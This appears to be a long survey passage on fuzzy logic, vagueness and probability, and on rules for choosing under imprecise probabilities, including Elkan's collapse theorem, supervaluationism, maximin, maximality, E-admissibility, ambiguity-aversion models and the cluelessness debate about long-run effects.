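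Using fuzzy rules for uncertainty therefore leads to mistakes. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, by the computer scientist Charles Elkan (1994), set off a long debate about this, and the journal printed it with fifteen replies. In one reply, deSilva and Attikiouzel imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed and nobody knows whether he survived. If we give "John Doe is alive" a value of 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and under the minimum rule so does "John Doe is both dead and alive".

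This is a good objection to using the minimum for ignorance, but not to using it for vagueness, since whether John Doe survived is not a vague question. Dubois, Prade and Smets say in their reply that confusing the two causes much of the trouble. They point out that any measure of uncertainty about ordinary true-or-false statements must break truth-functionality somewhere, unless it gives every statement 0 or 1. Under Zadeh's rules, if A has the value a, then "A and not-A" gets the smaller of a and 1 − a. A contradiction must get 0, so a can only be 0 or 1. Measures of uncertainty can still be partly truth-functional. The probability of A determines the probability of not-A, and the possibilities of A and B determine the possibility of "A or B".

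Elkan's own example shows how easy it is to miss the distinction. He defines a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside. Suppose the evidence for redness has strength 0.5 and the evidence for greenness 0.8. The minimum rule then gives "watermelon" 0.5. Elkan thinks it should get more, because the two findings support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets answer that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. They are right if the 0.5 already accounts for all the evidence. If it is based only on the inside, evidence of a green skin should raise it, and a probabilistic model of melons would do this automatically.

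### Elkan's collapse theorem

Elkan's main result is about fuzzy logic itself. He assumes Zadeh's three rules and adds that logically equivalent statements must have the same degree of truth. In classical logic, these two statements are equivalent, since both amount to "if A then B":

- not-(A and not-B)
- B or (not-A and not-B)

Suppose A is true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4. The first statement then has a degree of 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, and the second has a degree of max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. The extra assumption requires these two results to be equal, so A and B can't have those degrees. Elkan proved that, under this assumption, B must have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. So if any statement is completely true, every other statement must be completely true or completely false.

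The replies mostly disputed the extra assumption. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that nobody working on fuzzy sets had seriously proposed it, because the equivalence depends on the law of excluded middle, which fuzzy logic rejects. For example, if A is false and B is true to degree 0.5, the first statement is true to degree 1 and the second to degree 0.5. Klir and Yuan added that anyone can make a system collapse by imposing requirements that don't belong to it. Thirteen years later, in *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) gave simpler proofs intended to clarify what the theorems mean.

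These replies refute the claim that fuzzy logic is secretly two-valued. But Elkan had anticipated part of the objection. He showed that the collapse still happens if "equivalent" means equivalent in intuitionistic logic, which also rejects excluded middle, so someone who uses Zadeh's rules has to give up more than that controversial law. Elkan also thought that an engineer tidying up a knowledge base might easily replace one form of a rule with the other without noticing that this changes the conclusions. The engineer can avoid this practical problem by using only the equivalences that hold in fuzzy logic.

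### Borderline cases that are related

The philosopher Kit Fine raised a deeper objection in 1975. A blob of colour may lie on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are then both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" seems plainly false, because nothing can count as both. Fine called such relations among borderline cases penumbral connections. A truth-functional theory can't capture them, because it combines degrees of truth without regard to what the statements are about.

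Suppose Alf, at 180 centimetres, is tall to degree 0.7, and Bert, who is slightly shorter, is tall to degree 0.65. "Bert is tall and Alf isn't" should be false wherever we draw the line, but the minimum rule makes it true to degree 0.3. Łukasiewicz's rule correctly gives 0, but no truth-functional rule can get every case right. If someone is tall to degree 0.5, "he is tall and he is tall" and "he is tall and he isn't tall" both combine 0.5 with 0.5, so every such rule gives them the same degree. Yet the first should be as true as "he is tall", and the second seems to be false.

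A defender of fuzzy logic can deny that the second is false. Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier found in 2011 that many people will call a man of middling height "tall and not tall". But they might mean only that he is neither clearly tall nor clearly short, which isn't a contradiction. Even if they mean it literally, Fine's comparison between Alf and Bert is still an objection to fuzzy logic.

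Fine's alternative was to consider every acceptable way of making a word precise. A statement is true if it comes out true on all of them, and false if it comes out false on all of them. "He is tall or he isn't" is then true of a borderline man, even though neither half is. This theory, called supervaluationism, resembles reasoning with a credal set, since in both cases we accept whatever holds for every member of a set. It can also allow degrees of truth. If we give each possible cut-off for "tall" a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the degree to which a man is tall is the total weight of the cut-offs he reaches. Alf reaches every cut-off that Bert reaches, so "Bert is tall and Alf isn't" gets 0. These degrees obey the probability axioms and are not truth-functional. The objection therefore counts against the rules for combining degrees of truth, not against degrees of truth themselves.

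### Membership as the probability of using a word

Probabilists such as Lindley and Cheeseman interpret the degrees as probabilities. On this reading, if a man of 180 centimetres is "tall to degree 0.7", there is a probability of 0.7 that a speaker would call someone of that height tall. Elkan suggests the same reading, provided we know nothing else about the man. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, Cheeseman argues that fuzzy methods seemed necessary only because people took probabilities to be frequencies. He finds that once we treat probabilities as degrees of belief in a given context, the two approaches represent problems in exactly the same way, and that where their calculations differ, the probabilistic one assumes less.

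The man who is tall to degree 0.7 and fair-haired to degree 0.4 shows what Cheeseman means. If these are the probabilities that a speaker would apply each word, the probability that she would apply both could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Each rule in the table above picks one value from this range:

- The minimum, 0.4, is correct if everyone who would call him fair-haired would also call him tall.
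- The product, 0.28, is correct if the two judgements are independent.
- Łukasiewicz's rule, 0.1, is correct if the judgements overlap as little as possible.

A probabilist would find out how the judgements are related before choosing one.

This reading makes membership functions measurable, since we can ask a hundred people whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. It fits less well when all hundred agree that he is "sort of tall" and, if pressed, pick "tall" or "not tall" more or less at random, because the survey then measures how they respond to being pressed. The results also depend on what other words are available. Fewer people would choose "tall" if they could say "tallish", but the man would be no less tall. A speaker's choice of words is good evidence about degrees of truth, but the two don't have to be the same.

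Zadeh answered that probability and fuzzy logic are complementary. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, he complained that probability is not expressive enough as a language, and asked what we can infer from "it is very likely that Mary is young", such as how likely it is that she is not very young. In *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002), he went further and argued that probability theory should itself be based on fuzzy logic. He had already said in his reply to Elkan that any theory can be made fuzzy, so it means little to ask which kinds of uncertainty fuzzy logic covers. This makes the approach very flexible, but also makes it hard to say what would count against it.

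### The probability of a vague event

The two theories are easiest to combine when an agent is uncertain about a man's height and "tall" is vague as well. Suppose she thinks he is 170, 180 or 190 centimetres tall:

| Height | Probability | Membership in "tall" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 180 cm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 190 cm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

In 1968 Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event as its expected membership, which here is 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.51. Cheeseman would also get 0.51, but as the probability that a speaker who saw the man would call him tall. Their results differ for "tall and not tall". Under the minimum rule, the degrees of membership at the three heights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so the expected membership is 0.19. Cheeseman would get 0 if each speaker has a single cut-off, because no speaker would then call the man both tall and not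 tall.

Zadeh's question about Mary works in a similar way. Suppose for simplicity that "very likely" means a probability of exactly 0.9, so that Mary's expected membership in "young" is 0.9. Zadeh usually modelled "very" by squaring the membership. If Mary is certainly young to degree 0.9, she is very young to degree 0.81, and her expected membership in "not very young" is 0.19. If she is completely young with probability 0.9 and not young at all with probability 0.1, that expected membership is 0.1. Every other possibility gives a value in between, so the answer is a range from 0.1 to 0.19. When "very likely" is itself vague, we have to repeat the calculation for each probability it might mean. Zadeh admitted that such problems can require a lot of computation and that the answers may be too vague to be informative.

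### Betting on whether someone is tall

If statements can be partly true, the Dutch book argument needs a new kind of ticket, and a natural choice is one that pays $1 multiplied by the statement's degree of truth. A ticket on "he is tall" then pays $0.70 if the man is 180 centimetres tall, and one on "he isn't tall" pays $0.30. Together they pay $1 at any height, so an agent who would pay $0.60 for each loses $0.20 for certain, like the walker who overpaid for tickets on rain and no rain.

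Cuzzolin explains that de Finetti had already extended his coherence condition from events to quantities with many possible values, and a degree of truth is one such quantity. In 2001 Jeff Paris showed that the betting argument works for a range of non-classical logics, and in 2006 Daniele Mundici proved a version for Łukasiewicz's logic, which has infinitely many degrees of truth. An agent's prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are expected degrees of truth under some probability distribution over the ways the world might be. In the example above, she should pay $0.51 for a ticket on "he is tall".

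So an agent can accept that "tall" has degrees and still have a single probability distribution over heights. This argument depends on how the tickets pay, though. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the statement is completely true and nothing otherwise. If only the height of 190 centimetres makes the man definitely tall, and none of the three makes him definitely not tall, "tall" is worth $0.20 and "not tall" is worth nothing. Paris showed that prices of this sort are belief functions. The remaining 0.8 is the probability that the man is a borderline case, so it doesn't mean that the agent lacks evidence.

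Someone also has to settle both kinds of ticket. If two referees agree that the man is 180 centimetres tall but put his degree of tallness at 0.6 and 0.7, the bookmaker cannot work out which amount to pay by taking more measurements.

### Learning from a vague report

Suppose the agent hasn't seen the man, and a witness tells her only that he was tall. In 1978 Zadeh proposed using the membership function as a possibility distribution. Heights of 170, 180 and 190 centimetres then have possibilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1. The numbers are the same as before, but 0.7 is now how possible a height of 180 centimetres is given the word "tall", rather than how well the word fits a man known to be that height. From these values the agent can work out that "at least 180 centimetres" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.8.

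Zadeh stressed that an event can be possible without being probable. In his example, Hans could easily eat three eggs for breakfast but hardly ever does, so the possibility is 1 but the probability might be 0.1.

A precise Bayesian would treat the membership function as the probability of the report given each height, and multiply it by her prior probabilities. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the products again add up to 0.51, and dividing by this total gives probabilities of about 0.20, 0.41 and 0.39. The two methods rank the heights differently because Zadeh's ignores how common each one is. If only 1% of men were 190 centimetres tall, 39% were 180 and 60% were 170, the probability of 190 centimetres after the report would be about 0.02, though it would still be the most possible height. The agent should use such statistics if she has them. If she doesn't, she can use the possibility distribution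 to record what the witness said without inventing any. Dubois, in *Representing uncertainty*, notes that a fuzzy set can stand for a likelihood function, which is what the Bayesian multiplies by her prior, so the two approaches can share a model of the witness.

### Whether there is a hidden cut-off

Philosophers usually approach vagueness through the sorites paradox. Suppose that a man of 180 centimetres is tall, and that if a man of some height is tall, so is a man one millimetre shorter. Repeating this step a hundred times, it follows that a man of 170 centimetres is tall, and with enough further steps, that every man is tall.

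Fuzzy logic can explain why the argument is tempting. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "if A then B" falls short of complete truth by however much B is less true than A. If tallness declines evenly from 0.7 at 180 centimetres to 0.2 at 170, it falls by 0.005 with each millimetre, so each step of the argument is true to degree 0.995. That is almost completely true, but over 100 steps the small losses add up to 0.5.

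Critics object that this replaces one implausible boundary with many. There must now be an exact height at which a man first becomes tall to degree 1, and a fact about whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall to degree 0.7 or 0.71. In 1975 Zadeh introduced type-2 fuzzy sets, in which the degree of membership is itself fuzzy. In the simplest kind, each degree is an interval. If the memberships of the three heights are 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.9 to 1, the probability of "tall" is anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59. This is more cautious, but the ends of the intervals are exact too, and making them fuzzy leads to the same regress as with credal sets.

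Pelletier would use fewer degrees instead. We could grade an essay as good, so-so or bad, then grade a so-so essay as a good, so-so or bad example of its kind, and stop when further distinctions no longer help. He also has a logical reason to avoid infinitely many degrees. For every k from 0 to 1, there is a statement "A is not true to exactly degree k". These statements can't all be true, but any finite number of them can. Since a proof uses only finitely many premises, a logic that can express exact degrees has no system of proof that lets us derive a contradiction from every inconsistent set of statements. Engineers can probably ignore this problem, but it matters to anyone who wants fuzzy logic to replace classical logic as a general theory of reasoning.

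Epistemicists, including Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, think vagueness requires no new logic. They hold that "tall" has an exact cut-off in any context, perhaps 178.3 centimetres, and that we cannot find out what it is. On this view, one step in the sorites argument is false. Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that knowledge requires a margin for error. The cut-off depends on how people use the word, and slight differences in their usage would have moved it. Even someone who guessed it correctly could easily have been wrong, so she wouldn't know it.

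On this view, vagueness involves ordinary ignorance about a fact, and one probability distribution over heights and cut-offs can represent all of it. A membership of 0.7 becomes a credence of 0.7 that the cut-off is no higher than 180 centimetres, and the probability that the man in the table is tall is again 0.51. Epistemicism keeps classical logic, so it also answers Colyvan's objection to Cox's theorem. But most people find it hard to believe that our loose habits of speech could single out one exact height, and Williamson's margin for error explains only why we couldn't know such a height, not how our usage determines it. A probabilist can use the same mathematics without settling that question, by treating the cut-offs as the heights at which different speakers would start calling someone tall.

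## Choosing an action when probabilities are imprecise

An agent with a single probability function chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. An agent with a credal set usually gets a range of expected utilities for each gamble, and when the ranges overlap she needs another rule. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proposed several rules, which lead to different choices even in very simple cases.

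Suppose she knows only that a bent coin's probability of landing heads, which we can call H, is between 0.3 and 0.7. She has to choose one of four gambles:

| Gamble | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3.3 |
| g | 0 | 9 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| k | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

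Nobody recommends k, because h pays more whatever happens. The disagreement is about the other three.

### Rules that pick a winner

Maximin expected utility ranks gambles by their lowest expected utility, so it picks h. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares using this rule to playing against an opponent who chooses the worst probability for you. The rule assesses f as if the probability of H were 0.3 and g as if it were 0.7, although both gambles are on the same coin.

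The main complaint about maximin is that it is too pessimistic. If the agent's beliefs about H were vacuous, f and g would both have a lowest expected utility of 0, and she would have to choose a sure 0.01 over either. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, accepts that rationality may permit this much caution but denies that rationality requires it.

Maximax ranks gambles by their highest expected utilities and picks f. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise, which scores each gamble by

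α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's pessimism. With α = 1/2, f scores 5, g scores 4.5 and h scores 4, so she chooses f. She switches to h only if α is above 3/4. The rule is flexible, but nothing in her evidence about the coin tells her what α should be.

Under minimax regret, she chooses the gamble that minimizes the most she could miss out on. For each probability in the set, a gamble's regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best gamble available. If the probability of H is 0.3, f is worth 3 and g is worth 6.3, so f has a regret of 3.3. The regret of h is largest at 0.7, where f is worth 7 and h is worth 4. She chooses h because its largest regret, 3, is the smallest of the four.

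But this choice depends on g being available. Without g, the best alternative to f at 0.3 is h, so the largest regret of f falls to 1, while that of h is still 3. The agent should then choose f instead of h, even though she was never going to take g. The statistician Herman Chernoff recalled pointing out a problem of this kind to Savage, who argued for a while that it showed how good the rule was, then agreed that the rule was wrong.

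### Rules that narrow the choice

Other rules eliminate some gambles and let the agent choose any of the rest. Interval dominance rejects a gamble if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. Since h guarantees 4, the rule eliminates only k.

Maximality, Walley's preferred rule, compares two gambles under each probability function in the set and rejects one only if the other has a higher expected utility under all of them. The gamble f is better than h when the probability of H is above 0.4 and worse when it is below 0.4, so neither beats the other throughout the set. There is also no such winner between f and g or between g and h, so maximality, too, eliminates only k.

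Interval dominance can keep a gamble that maximality rejects. Suppose we add a gamble, similar to one Troffaes uses, that pays 10.2 if H and −0.6 if not. Its expected utility ranges from 2.64 to 6.96, so interval dominance keeps it. But f has a higher expected utility whenever the probability of H is below 0.75, as it is for every probability in the set. Maximality rightly rejects the new gamble, because the agent is sure that f is better in expectation.

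Under E-admissibility, which Levi defended, a gamble is acceptable only if it is best under at least one probability function in the set. The best gamble is f if the probability of H is above 9/19 (about 0.474) and g if it is below. At exactly 9/19, f and g are both worth 4.74, still more than h. Since h is never best, only f and g are E-admissible.

| Rule | Gambles it accepts |
|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | h |
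| Minimax regret | h |
| Maximax | f |
| Hurwicz, with α = 1/2 | f |
| E-admissibility | f, g |
| Maximality | f, g, h |
| Interval dominance | f, g, h |

### The dispute over the safe option

The choice between maximality and E-admissibility depends on whether the agent may take h. Troffaes argues against taking gambles like h. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between f and g. Her expected utility is then 5 if H and 4.5 if not, both higher than the 4 she would get from h.

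This is a good argument if she can randomise. But then the coin toss is one of her options, and maximality rejects h too. Troffaes points out that the two rules always agree when every random mixture of the options is available, or when there are only two options. They differ only when there are at least three options and the agent can't mix them, or won't stick to the result of the toss.

Mogensen, who calls E-admissibility the "liberal rule", objects that it accepts both options in a choice between h and f, or between h and g, yet rejects h when all three are available. The agent has to turn down h even though she doesn't prefer either alternative to it. A defender of E-admissibility can correctly answer that she would choose something other than h whichever probability she adopted from her set, but she hasn't adopted any of them. Maximality seems the more reasonable minimum requirement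 for someone who has suspended judgement.

Maximality also depends on what else is available, but in a less troubling way. Adding a sure payoff of 4.5 rules out h but not f, although the agent had no preference between them. We should expect this if the two gambles were incomparable rather than equally good.

### How the rules are related

Troffaes proves that every maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible choice is maximal, and every maximal choice survives interval dominance. E-admissible choices are maximal because, if a gamble is best under one probability function, no alternative can be better under all of them.

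Maximin choices are always maximal. If some alternative were better under every function, it would also have a higher lowest expected utility, so the original option would not have been the maximin choice. The same argument works for Hurwicz's rule and for minimax regret. But a maximin choice need not be E-admissible, as in the case of h.

Removing functions from the credal set can make the permissive rules reject options they had accepted, but never accept options they had rejected, whereas maximin can switch to an option it had rejected. Suppose the agent learns that the probability of H is at least 0.5. All three permissive rules now accept only f, which they had accepted before. Maximin switches from h to f, which it had previously rejected.

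Interval dominance also takes less computation than maximality. With 100 options, it requires 200 lower or upper expectations, while a direct test of maximality requires 9,900, one for each ordered pair. An analyst who wants to apply a stricter rule can therefore use interval dominance first to discard the worst options quickly.

### What economists assume about preferences

Economists usually start from preferences, as Savage did, and ask which axioms lead to which decision rule. Many use a framework in which an agent can mix acts. A half-and-half mixture of acts f and g gives her, in each state, an even chance of either act's payoff. Independence, the central axiom of expected utility in this framework, requires that if she prefers f to g, she also prefers a mixture of f and any third act h to a mixture of g and h in the same proportions.

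Siniscalchi explains in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* why an agent who dislikes ambiguity might violate independence. The half-and-half mixture of f and g is worth 5 or 4.5, depending on the state, so it protects her against the coin's unknown bias. Its lowest expected utility is 4.65, compared with 3 for f and 2.7 for g. She can therefore prefer a mixture to both of its parts, which independence forbids.

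David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility replaces the probability function with a capacity v, which gives the certain event 1, the impossible event 0, and no event more than any event that includes it. It need not be additive. Suppose an act has payoffs a₁ > a₂ > … > aₙ, and Eᵢ is the event that it pays at least aᵢ. Its value is

(a₁ − a₂) × v(E₁) + (a₂ − a₃) × v(E₂) + … + (aₙ₋₁ − aₙ) × v(Eₙ₋₁) + aₙ.

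The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each increase to the next-best payoff, weighted by the capacity of the event that she gets at least that payoff. For the football gamble that pays 10 for a win, 4 for a draw and −6 for a loss, with capacities of 0.4 for a win and 0.6 for "win or draw", the value is −6 + 10 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, which equals the gamble's lower expectation.

Multiplying each payoff by the capacity of its state can make an agent prefer an act that pays less in every state. If H and not-H each have a capacity of 0.3, an act that pays 4.1 if H and 4.2 if not-H would be worth 4.1 × 0.3 + 4.2 × 0.3 = 2.49, so the agent would prefer a sure 4. Schmeidler's formula gives the act a value of 4.13.

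The distinctive axiom of Schmeidler's model is comonotonic independence. Two acts are comonotonic if no state has a better outcome than another under one act and a worse outcome under the other. Independence has to hold only when all the acts involved are comonotonic, since such acts can't hedge each other. It need not hold for mixtures of f and g, because one does well exactly when the other does badly. The model covers people who like ambiguity as well as those who dislike it. With capacities of 0.7 for both H and not-H, f is worth 7 and the agent chooses in line with maximax.

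### Maxmin and the mixing of belief with taste

Maxmin expected utility, as economists call it, is the maximin rule derived from preferences. An act's value is

min E_p(f), taken over every p in a set C,

where E_p(f) is the expected utility of f under p. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard assumptions, including completeness and transitivity. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, says that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes any mixture of them at least as much. The fifth, certainty-independence, is the new one, and restricts independence to mixtures with a constant act. Mixing f half-and-half with a sure 4 raises its lowest expected utility from 3 to 3.5, exactly halfway to 4, because a constant hedges nothing.

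If the agent isn't indifferent between everything, the theorem also establishes that there is only one suitable closed and convex set C. Hill explains that C may not represent only her beliefs, because it can also reflect her attitude to uncertainty. If two agents have the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her set contains the other's. Suppose someone's evidence limits the probability of H only to between 0.3 and 0.7, but she chooses as if it were between 0.4 and 0.6. She may have some further belief about the coin, or she may be less cautious, and we can't tell which from her choices.

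Hill thinks this matters for public decisions, such as climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the beliefs and society the values. That division of labour fails if a reported set of probabilities already includes the experts' caution. This seems a stronger objection to inferring sets from people's choices than to credal sets themselves. Someone who bases her set on evidence, as Joyce recommends, can separate it from her attitude to risk or ambiguity, though an outsider who sees only her choices can't tell the two apart.

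### A second-order distribution with caution added

The smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji makes the separation explicit. The agent has a single second-order distribution μ over the possible probability functions, as a precise Bayesian does, but doesn't just average over it. She values an act by

Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p(f)),

where φ is an increasing function that measures her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, which means that it rises less and less steeply, losses from an unfavourable probability matter more than equal gains from a favourable one.

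Suppose she thinks the probability of H is either 0.3 or 0.7, and finds the two equally credible. The expected utility of f is then 3 or 7. With φ(x) = √x, the average of φ is (√3 + √7)/2 = 2.189, so f is equivalent to a sure payoff of 2.189² = 4.79. This is more than h pays, so she prefers f to h. With φ(x) = −x⁻³, which represents much more caution, f is equivalent to a sure 3.69, and she chooses h. She likes g less than f in both cases, since g is equivalent to 4.31 with the first function and 3.32 with the second. Her beliefs about the coin are the same in both cases, so her choice between f and h changes only because φ does.

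The model's distinctive assumption is that the agent uses expected utility, calculated with μ, to rank bets on which probability function is correct. She evaluates ordinary acts consistently with that ranking. Unlike a precise Bayesian, she does not combine the two levels of probability into one, which would make f worth 5.

Economists like the smooth model because it is easy to work with and separates belief from taste. But it requires an exact distribution over the possible biases, and Kaplan and Joyce thought an agent might have no basis for one. Hill also objects to how the model treats weight of evidence. How much evidence an agent has seems to be a fact about her beliefs, yet in this model it affects her choices only through φ, which is supposed to represent a taste.

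### Caution that depends on the stakes

Variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the sharp boundary of the credal set with a cost. The value of an act is

min [E_p(f) + c(p)], taken over all probability functions p,

where c(p) is 0 for the functions the agent finds most plausible and higher for the others. Maxmin is the special case in which c is 0 inside the set and infinite outside it. A model that macroeconomists use to design policies that are robust to errors in their theories is another special case.

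Suppose her most plausible probability for H is 0.5, and the penalty for any other probability p is 20(p − 0.5)². For f, the sum of expected utility and penalty is lowest at p = 0.25, where the expected utility is 2.5 and the penalty is 1.25. So f is worth 3.75, and she chooses h, which is worth 4. If all the payoffs are divided by ten, the lowest sum for f is at p = 0.475. Then f is worth 0.4875 and h only 0.4, so she switches to f when the stakes are smaller.

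Certainty-independence rules this out, because scaling payoffs down means mixing them with a sure 0. The distinctive axiom of variational preferences is weaker. If she prefers one act to another when both are mixed with some constant, she must still prefer it when both are mixed with any other constant in the same proportions. Adding 100 to every payoff therefore leaves her preference unchanged, but scaling every payoff up or down may change it.

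Hill's own model also lets the stakes matter, but explains why they should. The agent has a nested family of credal sets, each reflecting a different level of confidence. She might be fairly confident that the probability of H is between 0.45 and 0.55, and much more confident that it is between 0.3 and 0.7. A function D picks the set to use in each decision, with wider sets for higher stakes, and she values an act by

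min E_p(f), taken over every p in D(f).

If she uses the narrow set for the payoffs divided by ten, f is worth at least 0.45 and beats h. For the full payoffs she uses the wide set and chooses h. Hill weakens Savage's fourth postulate, under which a preference for betting on one event over another can't depend on the size of the prize.

The nested sets represent the agent's beliefs, and D represents her willingness to act on beliefs she isn't confident in. This resembles Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold, but adds a reason for setting the threshold higher or lower. The idea is attractive because people ask for better evidence before an operation than before a picnic. But it is hard to say what the stakes of a decision are. A payoff of 10 is a high stake if f is the largest gamble she will ever face, but may not be if she faces a thousand such gambles a year.

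### Giving up completeness

All these models give the agent a complete ranking. Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 to give up completeness and keep independence. His unanimity rule is

f is at least as good as g if and only if E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in C.

This is close to maximality, but Bewley also assumed that the decision maker keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability function in the set. If she already has h, she won't exchange it for f, since f is worse when the probability of H is below 0.4. If she already has f, she won't exchange it for h. If she starts with k, she should exchange it, but the rule doesn't determine which of the other three to take.

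Hill notes that few people dispute the preferences the unanimity rule does give. The status quo assumption is more questionable. It explains why people often stick with what they have, but two agents with identical beliefs and tastes can end up with different gambles just because they happened to start in different positions. Bewley's rule also needs a status quo, and someone choosing between two new treatments may not have one.

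### When the rule leaves the choice open

Jon Williamson argues that incomparable options leave an agent with imprecise credences paralysed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that imprecise probabilities are partly meant to represent options as incomparable, so incomparability can't be a flaw. An agent who follows maximality also isn't paralysed, since she can choose f, g or h without being irrational. The more serious complaint is that the theory offers her little guidance on which to choose.

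One response is to add a second rule that applies only to the options that survive the first. Levi's agent first removes every option that is not E-admissible, then compares the rest by security. If she measures security by the lowest expected utility, she chooses f over g, because the lowest for f is 3 and the lowest for g is 2.7. She doesn't choose h, which is safer than either, because she has already eliminated it.

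Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler suggested a similar division in 2010. They call the preferences that follow from unanimity "objectively rational", and the preferences that result from completing them with maximin "subjectively rational". On this view, an agent can insist that everyone should prefer h to k while admitting that her choice of h over f reflects her own caution.

Another response is that no special rule is necessary. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, follows Sarah Moss in holding that an agent with imprecise credences identifies with one precise credence when she acts. She might act on a probability of 0.6 for H and choose f, without believing that 0.6 is correct. Each decision then follows ordinary expected utility. Hill warns that unless she picks her probabilities coherently from one decision to the next, a series of choices could produce a sure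 loss. But if she always acts on the same number, the rest of the credal set no longer affects what she does, and a precise Bayesian will ask what it is for. The answer has to be that it records what her evidence supports.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

The indecision objection is most serious when an agent cares about all the consequences of her actions, however distant. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such an agent is clueless, because we know almost nothing about the distant effects of an action, which are likely to matter far more than the immediate ones. Mogensen illustrates this with the story of a boy in Passau who rescued another boy, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

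Unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation if they are as likely to be good as bad. Hilary Greaves accepted in 2016 that this reasoning works when we have no reason to expect the effects to go one way or the other. But often we have specific reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them, and she argued that imprecise credences may then be the right response.

Mogensen applies this to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that for between $757 and $3,197 it could do as much good as preventing a young child's death. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, consider this an easy choice.

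But preventing deaths also affects the size of the population. Some studies find that when child mortality falls, parents have so many fewer children that the population does not grow, while others find that births fall by less than deaths do. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be better, since it might produce more inventions but also do more damage to the environment. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction.

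A small change in the probability of extinction would be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies that the future is worth about 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose a donation prevents one death and may also raise or lower the probability of extinction by up to 10⁻¹⁵. Its expected value then ranges from 1 − 10 = −9 lives to 1 + 10 = 11 lives. If we ignore the long-run effects of granting a wish, the donation is better than the wish under some probability functions and worse under others, so maximality permits either charity.

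A precise Bayesian can still compare them, but her answer depends on a tiny difference in probability. If she thinks the donation has no effect on extinction on average, she should buy bed nets. If she thinks it raises the probability of extinction by 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, she should grant the wish. It is hard to believe that anyone's evidence distinguishes between these estimates. But she does at least have to commit to one of them, and many people will find it more credible that the unknown effects average out than that saving children's lives is no better than granting wishes.

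Mogensen claims only that nobody has given a good enough reason to reject maximality, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about the charities, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are. E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are only two options, but it might help when there are more. For instance, if bed nets are harmful because they increase the population, family planning should be better than either charity. If every scenario that counts against bed nets favours some third option in this way, E-admissibility rules out granting wishes. Mogensen doubts we know of enough alternatives whose own side effects are well understood.

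Projects that aim directly at the distant future don't obviously solve the problem either, since nobody can observe whether they work. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, generalizes the problem. Many of the relevant futures have never occurred to us, so we can't list the states to which we would assign probabilities. DiGiovanni argues that our intuitive comparisons can't account for these unknown possibilities precisely enough for us to say which of two strategies has the better consequences overall.

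Several people have answered DiGiovanni, some in an essay competition that Tremlett and Aldred (2026) launched in *Announcing*, with a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. One entry, *A note against the maximality rule*, considers an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If a pause would otherwise increase the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit ranges from −10% to 30% of that amount, so maximality recommends neither pausing nor continuing.

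*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality depends too heavily on the exact limits of the credal set, since an extreme function may be included only because of an arbitrary choice of limits. In the bent coin case, a gamble that pays 1,000 if H and −430 if not has an expected utility between −1 and 571. Maximality still permits the agent to take h instead, because when the probability of H is 0.3, the gamble's expected utility is −1 and h's is 4. If the set began at 0.31 instead of 0.3, the gamble's lowest expected utility would be 13.3, and maximality would no longer permit h.

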